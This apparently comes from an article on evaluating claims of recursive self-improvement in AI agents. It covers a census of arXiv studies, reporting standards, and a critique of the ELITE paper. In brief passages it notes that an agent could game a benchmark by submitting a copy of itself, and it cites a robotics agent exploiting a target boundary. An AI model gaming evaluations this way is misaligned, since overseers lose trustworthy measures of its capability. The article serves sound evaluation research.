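Repeating a benchmark with the improved system as the agent would supply the missing comparison. The harness task in Singularity-Bench is a convenient place to start, because a finished coding harness becomes a coding agent once it has a model to call. A team could run Opus 5.5 on the task again in the harness it wrote, and compare the results with those from Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. If the new harness produced better harnesses than Claude Code did over several runs, that would be an improver gain. Opus 5.5's original attempt cost $85 in model calls, so five attempts with each harness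 would cost roughly $850, plus GPU time and scoring.

An agent that can read its own source code could submit a copy of itself and match the previous score without improving anything. The test must prevent this, either by hiding the code or, more simply, by having both agents build a different kind of harness, such as a grader for web apps.

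## Judging a published claim of recursive self-improvement

Most published studies include only some of the tests described so far. To find out which ones, Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv on 17 October 2026 for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173, of which 106 were less than seven weeks old. They excluded surveys, position papers, pure theory and most benchmarks, which left 114 studies that ran a self-improvement loop and described the result. In 90 of these, the researchers call their own system recursive self-improvement. The rates below are for those 90 studies unless another group is named.

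### What the studies report

Each of the five claims needs its own evidence. The last column counts the studies that report the main test for each claim.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Weaker evidence that papers offer | Studies with the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Initial and final agents audited on held-out tasks, with an independent grader and equal budgets | A higher development score | 54 of 90 (60%) |
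| Accumulation | Audit scores from several rounds, on the same tasks | Development scores for each round | 27 of the 45 that claim it (60%) |
| Repeatability | Two or more full runs from the same start, each audited | Repeated tests of one final agent | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Improver gain | Earlier and later improvers compared from the same start with the same budget | A better final agent, or an evolving-versus-frozen comparison | 4 of the 26 that claim it (15%) |
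| Compounding | Several such comparisons with growing gains, and the total cost | Development scores that rise faster and faster | Not counted |

Another 27 studies tested the product on tasks that were only partly or not clearly held out. Fourteen also used the test tasks to choose something, such as which checkpoint to report. Five held out only some of the tasks behind their headline result, and eight did not explain how the test tasks related to the loop.

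Controls are less common. Only 37% of the studies compared their loop with a rival on the same budget, and 73% either reported a single full run or did not say how many they ran. Six of the 90 studies ran audits across rounds, audited their reruns and included a rival with the same budget.

Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report some comparison involving the improver, and the study's own method came out ahead in 22. The results are probably this one-sided partly because researchers left out comparisons that went badly. Most of these comparisons also test something else. Seven compared an evolving improver with a frozen one, and nine made other changes, such as freezing the evaluator. Three more used the same start but did not state equal budgets. That leaves four: STOP, MetaRSI, a drawing system called Sivia, and a study by Hyunin Lee and colleagues that tested how well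 a model optimized other agents' workflows before and after one round of self-improvement.

### How far to trust the census

An AI assistant did the first round of coding and made many mistakes. A person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which codes came from the assistant. The third reader sided with the person 174 times.

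The corrected sample suggests that the headline rates are too high. Of its 22 self-described recursive self-improvement studies, 45% tested on tasks not used for selection and 14% audited two or more reruns, compared with 60% and 22% in the full census. The sample is small (14% is three studies), so these rates are also uncertain. The count of 4 in 26 is more reliable because an independent coder checked every improver comparison.

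Searching by phrase also misses work that uses other words, including the original DGM paper. Chen and colleagues therefore coded 20 well-known studies separately and found a similar pattern: 25% had audited reruns and 20% had matched rivals. Of these studies, they credit only STOP with a matched same-start comparison, although the improver-only ablation in *Hyperagents* seems to meet their rule too.

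Finally, the census records only what authors report, so it would miss any team that reran its loop without mentioning it. The rates also don't show how many of the claimed improvements are real.

### Eight questions for a paper

Chen and colleagues end with a reporting standard for authors. A reader can use it as a list of questions:

1. Which of the five claims do the authors make? In the corrected sample, 55% of the studies had a scope gap, promising more than they tested.
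2. What changed during the run, and who changed it? The candidates are the model's weights, the harness, the improver and the evaluator. In the robotics study where the agent learned to stop on the target's boundary, people repaired the harness about twice for every skill the loop accepted.
3. What decided which changes to keep, and how many candidates were there? The more candidates a loop scores, the more it can gain from luck.
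4. Which tasks were held out, both from the loop and from the authors' own choices? In Athanor, a system that automates model training, the first score of a "best" candidate was above the average of its later scores in 19 of 23 cases.
5. Who or what graded the final agent? If a model did, how does it relate to the grader inside the loop, and did the authors validate it on the final agent's outputs?
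6. How many full runs were there, and did the authors audit each one? In MedForge-RSI, which detects medical deepfakes, the best result from a single run often failed to recur with other random seeds.
7. What rival had the same budget, and in what unit? *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares four ways to spend one budget: independent attempts at each task, repeated revision of an attempt, one evolving harness for all tasks, and a separate evolving harness for each task. The purpose is to distinguish a reusable harness from solutions found by spending more on the test tasks.
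8. Did an earlier and a later improver work from the same start? *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a further step, in which the later improver also revises itself. The control is a revision by the same improver without its newly acquired knowledge.

### The questions applied to one paper

A month after the census, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) described ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate), a loop that runs no benchmark tasks.

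In each round, a language model reads the current agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes, then proposes seven improvements. A coding agent implements each one in a separate copy of the current agent. Scripts reject copies that don't compile, don't load, or change forbidden files. The coding agent then reviews the remaining copies, reads the code of the most promising ones in full, and writes one new agent that combines the features that work together. If the new agent passes further operating checks, it replaces the current one.

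In one round, for example, one copy could report whether a command had failed but hung on very long output, and another could read the long output but did not report failures. The combined agent could read the long output and report failures.

Ren and colleagues ran ten rounds and then tested the final agent. These are the average scores, in percent, over three runs of each method with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

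| Agent | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | Polyglot, 50 tasks | Cost of one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | – |
| DGM | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | $8 |

Despite the paper's title, its abstract claims only that a coding agent can improve without anyone testing the candidates along the way. This is a claim about the resulting agent and how much testing it takes to produce it. An earlier survey by Ren and colleagues, which shares several authors with this paper, describes self-improving agents as systems that build up gains in capability from experience. That definition does not require the improver to get better.

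Only the harness changed. The prompts for proposing and combining improvements stayed the same, as did the checks. It is not clear from the paper which agent did the editing. An appendix refers to the coding agent described in the paper's section on the initial agent, which could mean that the initial agent made every edit and the improver never changed.

ELITE kept or rejected changes based on the model's own reading of the code, so a lucky benchmark score could not influence the loop. DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches, so their scores on those tasks are development scores. A variant of ELITE that kept whichever copy did best on 30 of the tasks shows the likely effect of selecting changes by benchmark score. It reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but did worse than the normal version on the other two benchmarks.

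*What was held out.* All three sets of tasks were held out from ELITE's loop, but Ren and colleagues may have used them to choose the number of proposals per round. They tried three, five, seven and nine on the same tasks and do not explain when they settled on seven. Seven had the best average, but only by half a point over nine, so this choice can't have mattered much.

The small test sets are a bigger problem, because ELITE's gain amounts to fewer than five tasks on SWE-bench Verified and fewer than three on Polyglot. But ELITE also gained 8.7 and 11.3 points on these benchmarks with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, and 8.0 and 6.0 points with Claude Opus 5.5 and a different starting agent. Chance is unlikely to explain all six gains.

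The benchmarks' own tests determined the scores, so the model's assessment of its code could not affect them. The paper does not report any search of the logs for copied fixes.

The ELITE comparison has only three runs per method, but the results are consistent. ELITE's three DeepSeek runs ended between 85.0% and 86.7% on SWE-bench Pro. On the other two benchmarks, all three beat every run of DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

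Neither of the systems compared with ELITE had the same budget, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Both spent several times as much, which favours them, so the mismatch doesn't weaken the claim that ELITE is cheap. But the paper doesn't give the final agent's cost per task. One feature that ELITE kept makes the agent review its patch in a second pass, so the final agent probably uses more computing than the initial one.

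A much simpler method might also have achieved most of the gain on SWE-bench Pro. In the first successful round of one run, six of the seven copies scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, although each had only one new feature. A variant that made one change per round, and so had nothing to combine, reached 81.7% on SWE-bench Pro and stayed at 64.0% on the other two benchmarks. It is odd that six different features would each add around 20 points. The features may overlap more than their descriptions suggest, or the initial agent's score of 60.0% may be unusually low for a reason unrelated to its code. Scoring the initial agent several more times would help distinguish between these explanations.

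*Earlier and later improvers.* Ren and colleagues did not compare them.

The evidence therefore supports the product claim, with some doubt about the size of the gain and the cost per task. It also suggests that the result is repeatable, since every repeated run produced a gain that held up in the audit.

The evidence that gains accumulate is weaker. In the one DeepSeek run with scores for every round, the first accepted change raised the agent's score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more accepted changes, two of which lowered the score, brought it to 86.7%, a gain of only three tasks. Han and colleagues warn against calculating a rate of improvement by dividing a final score by the number of iterations. Averaging the gain in this run would suggest a steady 2.7 points per round, although most of it came from the first change. The run with Claude Opus 5.5 looks more gradual, with scores of 71.7%,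 73.3%, 80.0% and 83.3% for the initial agent and the first, third and sixth accepted versions, but it is only one run.

The paper provides no evidence of improver gain or compounding.

### When to be lenient

A missing test is a fault only if the study's claim depends on it. Of the 90 studies in the census, 36 claim only a better product. These need good answers to the first five questions, but they don't need a same-start comparison, and they need a rival with the same budget only if they credit the gain to the loop.

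Cost is also an obstacle to repeating runs. Two more runs of DGM on SWE-bench would have added about $44,000. In such cases, Chen and colleagues accept a claim explicitly limited to one run. They also treat an inconclusive same-start comparison, like the one for AIDE², as a proper test with an uncertain result. Both choices are sensible, because a stricter standard would give researchers a reason not to publish small or disappointing comparisons.

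Cost is a weaker reason to skip a same-start comparison when the loop is as cheap as ELITE. A basic version would use the initial agent as the editor in three runs and the final agent in another three. The six runs would cost $48 at $8 each. Testing the six resulting agents on all 160 tasks would add about $50, based on DGM's search cost of less than six cents per task evaluation, or somewhat more if evolved agents are more expensive to run. Both editors should start from a better agent than the original, because almost any edit seems to improve that one.
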